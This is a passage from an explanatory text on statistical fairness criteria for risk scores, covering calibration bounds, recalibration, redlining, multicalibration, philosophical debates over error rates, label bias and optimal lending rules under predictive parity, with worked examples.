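If everyone has a score of 0.6, and 70% of one group repay but only 50% of an equally large second group, the gap is 0.1. For squared loss, the main theorem is

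sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The same bound applies to the calibration gap, the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate among people with the same score and group. A similar bound holds for logistic loss.

A short proof for squared loss has three steps.

1. The excess loss equals the average of (score − benchmark)². The benchmark is each person's true chance given X and A, and the randomness that remains adds the same amount to both losses.
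2. Among people with the same score and group, the repayment rate is the average of their benchmark values. If the score is usually close to the benchmark, it must therefore be close to this rate. More precisely, the calibration gap is at most √(excess loss), because an average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance.
3. If the score is close to the repayment rate in each group, it is also close to the pooled rate, so the group rates and the pooled rate are close to each other. Adding the two distances gives a sufficiency gap of at most 2 × √(excess loss).

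Liu and colleagues get a factor of 4 because they take a longer route in the last step. Even with the factor of 2, the guarantee is weak for realistic scores. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a gap of 0.2, and ensuring a gap below 0.05 requires an excess loss of about 0.0006. An analyst also can't normally check the condition, because nobody knows the benchmark's loss. The theorem is more useful for explaining why accurate scores tend towards sufficiency than for certifying any particular score.

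Liu and colleagues show that the square root can't be removed. They construct problems in which the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, but the sufficiency gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the learning method. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the rate is 1/√(pn). A group that supplies 1% of 10,000 training cases should therefore have roughly the same gap as a population with 100 training cases.

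Better prediction doesn't ensure separation. Liu and colleagues prove that the benchmark's deviation from separation is at least the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall base rate, multiplied by the share of the variance in outcomes that X and A leave unexplained. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.32, and three quarters of the variance is unexplained. Among people with the same outcome, the groups' average scores then differ from the overall average score by at least about 0.07 on average, however much training data is used.

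Their experiments fit the theory. They trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and divided the scores into ten bands. When the model could use sex and race, people in the same band had similar outcomes whatever their sex or race. Removing the group variable made the outcomes only slightly less similar, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in every band. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands for groups defined by age, education, working hours, or race and sex together. But overlapping intervals are a lenient test, because small groups have wide intervals that can hide a substantial gap.

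The sufficiency gap also fell as the model got more training cases or more features, but the deviation from separation did not fall with more cases. The results were noisier for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the model had seven features. There, the sufficiency gap by race fell with more data, while the deviation from separation settled at about 0.05. The sufficiency gap by sex stayed at about 0.03.

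### When accuracy is not enough, and recalibration

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts:

- the loss from having too few training cases to find the best model in the chosen family
- the loss from a family too simple to contain the best score that X allows
- the loss from not knowing A, which equals the average variance of the benchmark among people with the same X

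More data reduces the first part and a richer model reduces the second. The third remains unless X reveals the group or the group adds nothing to the prediction. Suppose all applicants have identical files in the example where 70% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group repay. The best score that ignores the group is then 0.6 for everybody, with an excess loss of 0.01 and a sufficiency gap of 0.1, however many past loans the bank has on record. This is why *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes calibration as often satisfied by default, but only if the data contain enough features that predict the protected attribute.

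The COMPAS score comes close to satisfying sufficiency by race but fails by sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. ProPublica's figures had already shown the failure by sex for the high-risk label. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and that the gap was about two points across the scale. Grouping risk estimates into bands can't explain this gap. If the estimates were accurate and the cutoffs were the same for everyone, the average risk within a band could differ by sex, but women in a higher band would still be riskier on average than men in a lower one.

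The standard repair is recalibration by group. The analyst takes past cases, computes the outcome rate at each score within each group, and replaces the score with that rate. In the example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for the other. When there are too few cases at each score, the analyst can fit a smooth curve instead, such as a logistic regression of outcome on score within each group. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) classes recalibration as post-processing because it changes only the model's output.

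Recalibration requires the decision maker to use the protected attribute. Some places accept this for sex. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 on the ground that it makes the assessments more accurate. Using race is harder to justify legally, because US constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect. An official who may not use race has to rely on the other features carrying enough of the same information.

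Liu and colleagues prove that recalibration works whatever the original score was. For any summary of the features, each person's new score is the outcome rate among members of the same group with the same summary. These new scores are always calibrated in every group, however little of the available information they use.

### Redlining with a sufficient score

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in districts with high default rates. The bank therefore scores applicants by district and ignores everything else, including race. If Black and white applicants from the same district default equally often, the score still satisfies sufficiency.

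Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 80 live in the North and 20 in the South. In group B, 20 live in the North and 80 in the South. A steady income is the best predictor of repayment. In both groups, 75% of people with a steady income would repay, as would 25% of those without one. In each group, 90% of applicants in the North and 40% of those in the South have a steady income.

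A lender that looks only at the district gives everyone in the North a score of 0.70 and everyone in the South a score of 0.45. A lender that looks at income gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Both lend to everyone with a score above 0.5.

| | District only | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 80 | 80 |
| Loans to group B | 20 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), both groups | 0.70 | 0.75 |
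| False omission rate (FOR), both groups | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate, group A | 0.92 × 0.93 ≈ 0.86 | 0.92 |
| True positive rate, group B | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.625 | 0.75 |

In group A, the district lender makes 56 loans that the borrowers would repay, compared with the income lender's 60, so its true positive rate is 0.86 instead of 0.92. In group B, it makes only 14 such loans, compared with the income lender's 37 or 38. It refuses 32 people from group B in the South who have steady incomes, and lends to people in the North who don't.

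Both scores and both sets of decisions satisfy sufficiency exactly, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two lenders. Error rates would raise more suspicion, because the gap in true positive rates is 58 percentage points for the district lender and 17 for the income lender. But they wouldn't be conclusive either, since even the income lender has a gap. The example also shows that the converse of Liu and colleagues' theorem is false, because the district score has a sufficiency gap of zero despite an excess loss of about 0.04.

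The district lender also loses money by turning away good customers. Corbett-Davies and Goel count this as discrimination in Gary Becker's sense, in which a decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group. They add that no malice is necessary, since an inexperienced analyst might leave out an important predictor.

Coarse risk bands can also hide a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that an official can set different cutoffs for two groups and still produce low, medium and high bands that satisfy sufficiency. If the official then detains everyone in the high band, some people in one group go to jail while equally risky people in the other go free.

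### Calibration for many groups at once

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues tried to close this loophole by requiring calibration for far more groups. Their criterion, multicalibration, covers a collection of groups that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap. A score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group in the collection and every score v, the average true chance of the outcome among group members with score v is within α of v. The definition ignores up to a share α of each group, so that a few rare scores don't decide the result.

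Their algorithm can start by giving everybody a score of 0.5, or start from an existing score. It then repeats these steps:

1. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
2. For each group and band with enough members, compare the average score with the observed outcome rate.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance allows, shift the score of everyone in that group and band by the difference, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
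4. Stop when no group and band needs a shift.

Suppose the auditor of the district lender uses a collection of two groups, all applicants and those with a steady income. In the South, 40 people with a steady income have a score of 0.45, but 75% of them would repay, so the algorithm raises their scores by 0.30. The 60 people still at 0.45 have a repayment rate of 25%, so the check on all applicants lowers their scores by 0.20. The Southern applicants now have the scores that the income lender would give them, and the 32 people in group B with steady incomes get their loans.

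The algorithm has to stop because each shift brings the scores closer to the true chances. Shifting m people by δ to match their outcome rate reduces the total squared distance from the true chances by m × δ². The two shifts above reduce it by 40 × 0.30² = 3.6 and 60 × 0.20² = 2.4. The total starts at no more than the number of people and can't fall below zero, which limits the number of shifts.

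This also explains why multicalibration usually doesn't conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it need not raise an existing predictor's average squared error by more than 6α, where α is the tolerance, and that any large change it makes to the scores is an improvement. The first guarantee is loose. With a tolerance of 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, which is more than the district lender's excess loss.

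The number of past cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so an analyst can protect many groups without collecting much more data. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the algorithm must check each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a much faster method that worked for every collection of groups would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe to be hard.

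Multicalibration protects only people whom the recorded data can identify. If the bank never asks about income, no collection of groups can separate the strong Southern applicants from the weak ones. The bank can therefore still discriminate by choosing what to record.

### Coins in two rooms

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to strengthen calibration instead of requiring equal error rates, and used a weather forecast to explain one reason. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. It is hard to call these forecasts unfair, even though the first city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's, because nobody could have told the first city's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

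The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more general argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Imagine that everyone holds a coin with its own chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads the exact chance from each coin, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads when it is above 50%. Each person then flips their coin. Hedden argues that these predictions are perfectly fair, because each depends only on the person's own coin and not on the room.

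Suppose each room has 20 people and the flips come out exactly as the chances suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 15 with a 60% chance, 5 with a 20% chance | 10 with a 70% chance, 10 with a 30% chance |
| People who flip heads | 10 | 10 |
| Share predicted to flip heads | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| FOR | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.30 |

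The predictions violate independence, separation and both halves of sufficiency for decisions, even though the base rates are equal. If the predictions are fair, none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion they satisfy, because each score equals the rate of heads among people with that score. The example therefore gives no reason to reject calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't prove that fairness requires it. Redlining shows that calibration isn't enough for fairness.

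The argument therefore counts against the view that every fair decision must have equal PPV and FOR, but not against sufficiency of the score.

One reply comes from "People Are Not Coins", a 2022 paper by Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues. A coin has its own chance of landing heads, and the predictor knows it. A bank predicts repayment from the records of other people who resemble the applicant, and someone must decide which resemblances count. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. They do show that the coin example leaves out a major source of unfairness, because a predictor who knows each coin's chance can't estimate it carelessly. But they need a further argument to show that equal error rates are the right remedy.

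Evidence from Broward County suggests that false positive rates can be a poor measure of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated defendants' risk of violent reoffending, and their estimates ranked defendants about equally well within each racial group. The chance that a reoffender had a higher score than a non-reoffender was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. But with a single cutoff, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the estimates for Black defendants worse by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. The false positive rates became equal only when the 76% had fallen to 57%, barely better than guessing. Comparing false positive rates can therefore miss careless prediction or wrongly suggest it.

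Another reply is that race and sex have a social meaning that rooms lack. A person whose group has faced discrimination may have a stronger claim against unequal errors than someone in room A. Hedden's defenders can answer that past injustice may make the world unfair, and may justify helping the group, without making an accurate prediction unfair. Much of this disagreement is about whether "fairness" should describe only the prediction or also what people do with it.

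### The weight of each kind of error

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness, arguing that fairness concerns actions. According to *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022), her paper *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* argues that predictive accuracy mainly concerns what to believe about a person, and error rates mainly concern what to do. If a court balances wrongful detention against wrongful release differently for different groups, it gives their interests unequal weight.

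The ratio of false positives to false negatives is a natural sign of this balance. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, this ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants. On Hellman's view, a difference like this needs an explanation, because it suggests that the system gives less weight to avoiding wrongly labelling defendants as risky when they are Black than when they are white.

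However, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an unreliable guide to how the predictor weights them. In both rooms, the predictor uses a 50% cutoff, which gives the two errors equal weight. Yet room A has six false positives and one false negative, while room B has three of each. The ratio depends on how the chances are distributed as well as on the cutoff, the same infra-marginality problem that affects PPV. Hellman's argument is more useful when the cutoffs are hidden, as long as one treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

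Loi and Heitz see no contradiction between Hellman and Hedden. Hedden denies that equal error rates are necessary in every possible situation, and Hellman doesn't claim that they are. That leaves open whether some situations require equal error rates and others require calibration.

### Who bears the cost of a bad score

Loi and Heitz try to settle this with a definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. In outline, a decision maker discriminates against people by treating them worse because they belong to a socially important group, such as a sex or an ethnic group. The treatment must also either be a kind that leaves the group's members worse off when it is common, or come from hostility or a belief that they are inferior. Loi and Heitz then ask when violating sufficiency makes one group worse off.

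In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service that shows them the chance that they will like each film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one is worth −1 and skipping a film is worth 0. A film with chance p is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, and they should watch it when p is above 0.5. Ann's scores equal her true chances of liking each film. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gains 0.25 per recommendation on average.

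Bob's scores are wrong, but he trusts them. If they are all 0.2 too high, he also watches films that he has only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If the service makes this kind of error for men in general, it leaves men worse off than women, and Loi and Heitz conclude that it discriminates against men.

Equal error rates wouldn't prevent one group from being harmed more than the other. Suppose men and women equally often watch a film they should have skipped, but the men's mistakes involve films with a 10% chance of pleasing them and the women's involve films with a 40% chance. If a film they like counts as 1, a film they dislike as −1, and skipping as 0, men lose 0.8 on average per mistake and women lose 0.2.

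The example is convincing about Bob, but it overstates the value of calibration, which is only one part of the accuracy users need. Ann's scores are both calibrated and as informative as possible. If the service scored every film 0.5 for her, her scores would still be calibrated but useless to her. Bob would do better with scores that are slightly wrong but informative.

In the second case, a judge decides which prisoners to release. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. If the judge detains the same share of harmless men and harmless women, these two groups suffer equally on average. But if men and women reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, the judge's high-risk and low-risk labels can't also satisfy sufficiency. Loi and Heitz conclude that this violation isn't discrimination,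 because neither group is worse off.

This conclusion depends heavily on how one counts harm. Suppose half of the men and 80% of the women are harmless, and the judge wrongly keeps 20% of the harmless people in each group in prison. That is 10% of all men but 16% of all women. Someone who cares about the average harm to a whole group would ask the judge to lower the rate for harmless women to 12.5%, which violates separation too. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this alternative and note that it doesn't require sufficiency either. They leave out any harm to prisoners who would have reoffended and to the victims of people the judge releases.

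In Loi and Heitz's two cases, only the labels need to violate sufficiency, because the judge can apply separate cutoffs to a calibrated score. The cases are therefore compatible with Hedden's view that a fair score must be calibrated. Loi and Heitz defend their focus on the labels on the grounds that the label, not the underlying score, decides whether a prisoner goes free. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that calibration matters most when people use a raw score to decide for themselves, while someone who decides about others has more ways to make the results fair. They also limit their claim to discrimination as Lippert-Rasmussen defines it, so violating sufficiency might still be unfair in another sense, or wrong for a different reason.

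### Biased labels

All these arguments assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that label bias, meaning errors in the recorded outcome, is perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues name unfair data as the most important problem that multicalibration doesn't address.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a widely used algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. It used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of need. This favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed. Such a score can satisfy sufficiency for costs, but if hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients will be sicker than white patients with the same score.

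Errors in the features are easier to handle than errors in the outcome. Suppose police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for selling drugs. Past drug arrests then exaggerate how much Black defendants have offended compared with white defendants. If the outcome is recorded correctly, a model that knows each defendant's race can learn to give these arrests less weight, and recalibrating by group has a similar effect. But if the outcome itself is arrest, the model learns to predict policing as well as crime, and recalibration only makes its scores match the biased record more closely.

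*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, proves that when labels are wrong at different rates in different groups, enforcing sufficiency on the recorded labels makes the score miscalibrated across groups for the true labels.

A simple case shows why. Suppose police catch 50% of offenders in group A and 80% in group B, whatever their score, and never arrest an innocent person. Then in each group

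arrest rate at score s = offence rate at score s × share of offenders caught

Suppose police arrest 50% of offenders in group A and 80% in group B, and arrest no one else. If 40% of the people with a certain score are arrested in each group, the score satisfies sufficiency for arrests. But the offence rates are 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% in group A and 0.4 / 0.8 = 50% in group B, so a judge who treats people with this score alike is much too harsh on group B compared with group A. If instead 50% of the people with a certain score offend in each group, the arrest rates are 25% and 40%, and an auditor who relies on arrests would wrongly report a violation.

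The paper also proposes training with a penalty based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group still helps predict the outcome once the score is known. This quantity is zero exactly when sufficiency holds, as *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* explains for a model's features. The penalty minimises an upper bound on the sufficiency gap.

In experiments on eight tabular, image and text datasets, with both artificial and real label errors, the method reduced the sufficiency gap by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of overall accuracy. That figure is the best result, not a typical one, so the improvement looks modest.

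A better outcome measure may help more. An analyst can't tell from arrest records alone what share of offenders the police catch in each group, and so needs outside evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes in the US is in line with victims' reports and with people's accounts of their own offending. But for drug crimes, there is evidence that police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic offenders than white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore favour predicting arrests for violent crime instead of arrests for any crime. Lenders have an easier task because they want to predict missed payments, which they can observe directly, although only for people who received a loan.

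## The best decision rule under predictive parity alone, 2022

If a regulator requires a bank to satisfy predictive parity, the bank's positive predictive value (PPV) must be equal across groups, but its false omission rate (FOR) can differ. In 2022, Baumann and colleagues studied which rule is most profitable under this constraint, as did Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*. The best rule is usually a separate cutoff for each group, as it is under independence or separation. But in some populations the bank profits most by refusing one group's strongest applicants and lending to its weakest.

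### Why other constraints lead to cutoffs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved their results on group-specific cutoffs by showing how to improve any other rule. Suppose a bank must select equal shares of each group, and it accepts someone with a score of 0.4 while refusing a member of the same group with a score of 0.8. Swapping the two gives the bank a better borrower without changing the group's selection rate. The bank can make such swaps unless it already uses a cutoff in each group.

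Other constraints need different swaps. If the bank must keep a group's true positive rate fixed, it can replace two people who score 0.4 with one who scores 0.8. The expected number of borrowers who repay stays at 0.8, but the expected number of defaults falls from 1.2 to 0.2. If the bank must keep the false positive rate fixed, it can replace one person who scores 0.2 with two who score 0.6. The expected number of defaults stays at 0.8, and the expected number of borrowers who repay rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

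These constraints have in common that they are linear in the decision rule. Let d(s, a) be the chance that the bank selects someone from group a with score s. If the scores are group-calibrated, then

selection rate = sum over s of P(s | a) × d(s, a)

true positive rate = sum over s of s × P(s | a) × d(s, a) / base rate

The population fixes everything here except d, so each rate is a weighted sum of the bank's choices.

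Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the cutoffs for linear constraints from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This 1933 result shows how a statistical test can detect as many real effects as possible at a given rate of false alarms. Maximising accuracy under a linear fairness constraint is the same mathematical problem. For equal selection rates and equally costly errors, the best cutoffs are

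1/2 + t / (2 × population share of one group)

1/2 − t / (2 × population share of the other group)

where t is the number closest to zero that makes the selection rates equal. The cutoffs move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of applicants and the larger group's cutoff rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the smaller group's cutoff falls to 0.30.

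### Why equal PPV is different

In the same notation,

PPV = [sum over s of s × P(s | a) × d(s, a)] / [sum over s of P(s | a) × d(s, a)]

The denominator of PPV is the selection rate, which depends on the decision rule. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) therefore classify PPV and FOR as "linear fractional", and selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates as linear.

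In the four-score example, the low group has 10, 20, 30 and 40 applicants at scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the high group has 50, 30, 10 and 10. Lending only to people who score 0.8 satisfies predictive parity, and so does lending only to people who score 0.6, because all borrowers then have the same score. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules. On average it makes 15 loans in the low group, of which borrowers repay 10, and 40 in the high group, of which they repay 29. The PPVs are 0.667 and 0.725, so the mixture violates predictive parity even though both rules satisfy it.

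Mixing two rules that satisfy predictive parity can produce one that violates it, which can't happen with a linear constraint. As a result, a search may settle on a rule that beats all similar rules but isn't the best overall. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) points out that an earlier framework for linear constraints couldn't handle predictive parity, because the rule determines whose outcomes are compared.

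The difficulty disappears if the bank first fixes the common PPV at some value v. The constraint then becomes

sum over s of (s − v) × P(s | a) × d(s, a) = 0

which is linear again. It requires the scores of the people selected in each group to average v. The bank can find the best rule for each value of v and then choose the best v.

### Selecting as many people as possible

Baumann and colleagues solve the problem in these two steps. Because each loan adds the borrower's chance of repaying minus the cost threshold c, a bank that selects n people whose chances average v gains

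n × (v − c)

Once v is fixed, the gain depends only on how many people the bank selects.

Suppose the bank in the example can make only 40 loans, all to people who score 0.8. Its profit and both PPVs would be the same whether it gave the low group ten of those loans or just one, so predictive parity doesn't protect the low group in this case.

If the bank can make as many loans as it likes, it wants the largest possible n at any v above c. Below c, each loan loses money on average, so the bank would select one person per group, the minimum needed to define a PPV. The groups no longer affect each other, so the bank only has to find the largest selection in each group whose scores average v.

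If v is above the group's base rate, the bank uses an ordinary cutoff, accepting people from the highest score down until their average score falls to v. The average falls gradually and would reach the base rate if the bank accepted everyone, so it reaches v before then. No other rule can select more people at that average, because choosing the highest scorers gives the highest average for any given number of people.

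If v is below the group's base rate, this method fails, because the average score of the top scorers never falls below the base rate. The bank has to start with the lowest scorers and work up until the average rises to v. The result is an upper-bound threshold, where the bank accepts everyone below a cutoff and refuses everyone above it.

Baumann and colleagues assume large groups whose scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1. With only a few score values, the bank needs a lottery at the cutoff to reach most values of v. Benger and Ligett give a formula for this case. If the cutoff falls at score s, then

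PPV = s + [sum over higher scores h of P(h) × (h − s)] / selection rate

In the low group, 10% of applicants score 0.8. With the cutoff at 0.6, the sum is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the PPV is 0.6 + 0.02 / selection rate. A PPV of 0.725 therefore requires a selection rate of 16%.

### The best rule for the four-score bank

The bank weights both errors equally, so c is 0.5. The table gives the largest number of loans it can make for each of several values of the common PPV. Fractional counts are averages over the lottery.

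| Common PPV | Loans, low group | Loans, high group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 10 | 50 | 0.660 |
| 0.750 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 0.680 |
| 0.725 | 16 | 80 | 0.696 |
| 0.689 | 22.5 | 90 | 0.693 |
| 0.667 | 30 | 94.3 | 0.687 |
| 0.640 | 33.3 | 100 | 0.667 |
| 0.600 | 40 | 80 | 0.600 |

The best common PPV is 0.725, which the high group has without any constraint. The high group's rule therefore stays the same, and it gets 80 loans. In the low group, the bank accepts all ten people who score 0.8 but only 30% of those who score 0.6, so the group's selection rate falls from 30% to 16%.

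Enforcing predictive parity lowers the bank's accuracy only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.696. Sufficiency also requires equal FORs, but the gap between them grows, because the low group's FOR rises from 0.286 to 0.338 while the high group's stays at 0.300.

Which group's rule has to change depends partly on how many people apply from each group. If twice as many people applied from the low group, with the same mix of scores, the best common PPV would be 0.667. The low group's rule would then stay the same, and the bank would lend to about 94% of the high group, including some people with only a 20% chance of repaying.

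In the last row of the table, the common PPV of 0.6 is below the high group's base rate of 0.64. To lower the high group's PPV to 0.6, the bank has to refuse 20 of the 50 people in that group who score 0.8, while accepting everyone in the group with a lower score. This bank would never choose that rule, but other banks would.

### When the strongest applicants are refused

Baumann and colleagues simulated a bank that gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, which makes c equal to 0.3. They drew repayment chances from Beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1, and solved the problem for three populations. In the first two populations, both groups are the same size. In the third, the group with the higher base rate is a tenth the size of the other.

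| Population and group | Base rate | PPV with one cutoff at 0.30 | Best rule under predictive parity | Common PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weaker group | 0.58 | 0.65 | Accept above 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1, stronger group | 0.60 | 0.63 | Accept above 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2, weaker group | 0.39 | 0.51 | Accept above 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2, stronger group | 0.60 | 0.63 | Accept above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3, weaker group | 0.39 | 0.51 | Accept above 0.37 | 0.56 |
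| 3, stronger group | 0.60 | 0.63 | Accept below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In population 1, the weaker group starts with the higher PPV because its scores are more spread out, so predictive parity lowers its cutoff. In population 2, it starts with the lower PPV, and the constraint reduces the share of its applicants who are accepted from about 65% to 41%, while the stronger group's acceptance rate rises from 92% to almost 100%. Baumann and colleagues expect this second pattern to be common in practice, because a disadvantaged group with a similarly shaped distribution usually has the lower PPV under a single cutoff.

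Population 3 differs from population 2 only in its group sizes. The bank now accepts 88% of the stronger group and refuses the roughly 12% who are most likely to repay. Most of its customers belong to the weaker group, so raising that group's PPV to 0.60, as in population 2, would mean giving up many profitable loans. At a PPV of 0.56, the bank can lend to about 53% of the weaker group instead of 41%. To match that PPV in the stronger group, whose base rate is 0.60, the bank has to turn away that group's best applicants.

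The same thing happens to the four-score bank if it has these gains and losses and the high group shrinks to ten applicants, five scoring 0.8, three scoring 0.6, one scoring 0.4 and one scoring 0.2.

| Rule | Loans, low group | Loans, high group | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 60 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 175 |
| Best rule under predictive parity | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 154 |
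| Best rule under predictive parity that uses ordinary cutoffs | 33 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 147 |

The best rule under predictive parity has a common PPV of 0.533. In the high group, the bank accepts all five people who score 0.6 or less, including the one with a 20% chance of repaying. It accepts only one of the five who score 0.8 and picks that person by lottery.

Baumann and colleagues say that a rule satisfies within-group fairness if it never rejects someone while selecting a lower-scoring member of the same group. They call an upper-bound threshold an extreme form of within-group unfairness. It is hard to defend as fair, because four strong applicants lose their loans and the low group gains nothing compared with a single cutoff.

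An auditor might not notice this rule from the bank's loan records, because borrowers from both groups would repay 53% of the time. The FORs, 0.8 in the high group and 0.2 in the low group, would reveal it, but the bank can't compute them because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A regulator could require ordinary cutoffs as well as predictive parity. In this example, that would reduce the bank's profit by only 7, but the low group would get 33 loans instead of 60, because the bank would have to raise that group's PPV to 0.64, the lowest value that ordinary cutoffs can achieve in the high group. Banning reversals therefore protects the strongest applicants in the high group but leaves fewer loans for ordinary applicants in the low group.

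### A condition that rules this out

Zeng and colleagues found a condition under which the best rule always uses ordinary cutoffs. First apply the single cutoff c to everyone. The condition is that

lowest PPV in any group ≥ highest base rate in any group

The four-score bank meets the condition when c is 0.5, because the lowest PPV, 0.667, exceeds the highest base rate, 0.64. When c is 0.3, the condition fails because the low group's PPV is 0.533.

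In outline, the proof has two cases. If the common PPV is above every base rate, ordinary cutoffs select the most people at that PPV, so they are best. If it is below some group's base rate, the bank can switch to ordinary cutoffs and raise the common PPV to the highest base rate. The condition ensures that no group's cutoff has to rise above c to reach that level, so the bank never has to refuse anyone worth accepting, and the new rule is better than the old one.

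The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It holds in Baumann and colleagues' population 1, where the lowest PPV is 0.63 and the highest base rate is 0.60. It fails in populations 2 and 3, where the lowest PPV is 0.51, yet ordinary cutoffs are still best in population 2.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that if the condition fails, ordinary cutoffs stop being optimal once one group is large enough. Suppose the majority's PPV with the cutoff at c is below the minority's base rate. Let t be the cutoff at which the majority's PPV reaches that base rate, and suppose a share δ₂ of the majority have chances between c + δ₁ and t. Then no rule with ordinary cutoffs is optimal if

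majority's share of the population > 2 / (2 + δ₁ × δ₂)

A bank that uses ordinary cutoffs in both groups can't bring the minority's PPV below its base rate, so it has to raise the majority's cutoff to at least t. It then loses at least δ₁ × δ₂ per majority member. If the bank instead uses a reversed rule in the minority, it avoids this loss and, by a generous estimate, loses at most 2 per minority member. The reversed rule therefore does better if the majority is large enough.

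Because the estimate is generous, the bound is very conservative. For population 3, it guarantees a reversal only if the majority makes up more than about 99.6% of applicants, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that one already occurs at 91%. The theorem shows that reversals are possible in many populations, but a bank can't use it to work out when to expect them.

The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above c, because everyone selected has at least a probability c of Y = 1. Zeng and colleagues give hiring and university admissions as examples, where few candidates succeed, and lending, where a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns. Lending is a less convincing example because, although a high c helps, most borrowers repay, so base rates are high too. If 97% of one group would repay, the condition holds only if at least 97% of the borrowers in every other group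 repay.

### The same problem for equal FOR

Baumann and colleagues derive the solution for equal FOR by swapping selection and rejection. The bank gains c − p by rejecting someone whose chance is p instead of selecting them. If it rejects m people and its FOR is q, it therefore gains m × (c − q) compared with selecting everyone. At any q below c, it gains most by rejecting as many people as possible in each group. If q is below the group's base rate, it rejects the lowest scorers, which gives an ordinary cutoff. If q is above the base rate, it rejects the highest scorers.

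For the four-score bank with c at 0.5, the best common FOR is 0.286. The low group already has this FOR, so its rule stays the same. The bank lowers the high group's FOR from 0.300 by accepting a quarter of the group's ten people who score 0.4. Accuracy falls only from 0.71 to 0.7075, and the PPV is 0.667 in the low group and 0.715 in the high group.

Equal FOR therefore costs this bank less than equal PPV, and nobody loses a loan under it. But both constraints benefit the high group relative to the low group, because the low group gets 14 fewer loans under equal PPV and the high group gets two or three more under equal FOR.

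### Detention decisions

Baumann and colleagues also applied their solutions to ProPublica's COMPAS data. They trained a logistic regression that predicted reoffending with an accuracy of 0.69. They divided defendants into Caucasian and non-Caucasian groups, which had base rates of 0.40 and 0.49. Here Y = 1 means reoffending and D = 1 means detention, so a lower cutoff is harsher.

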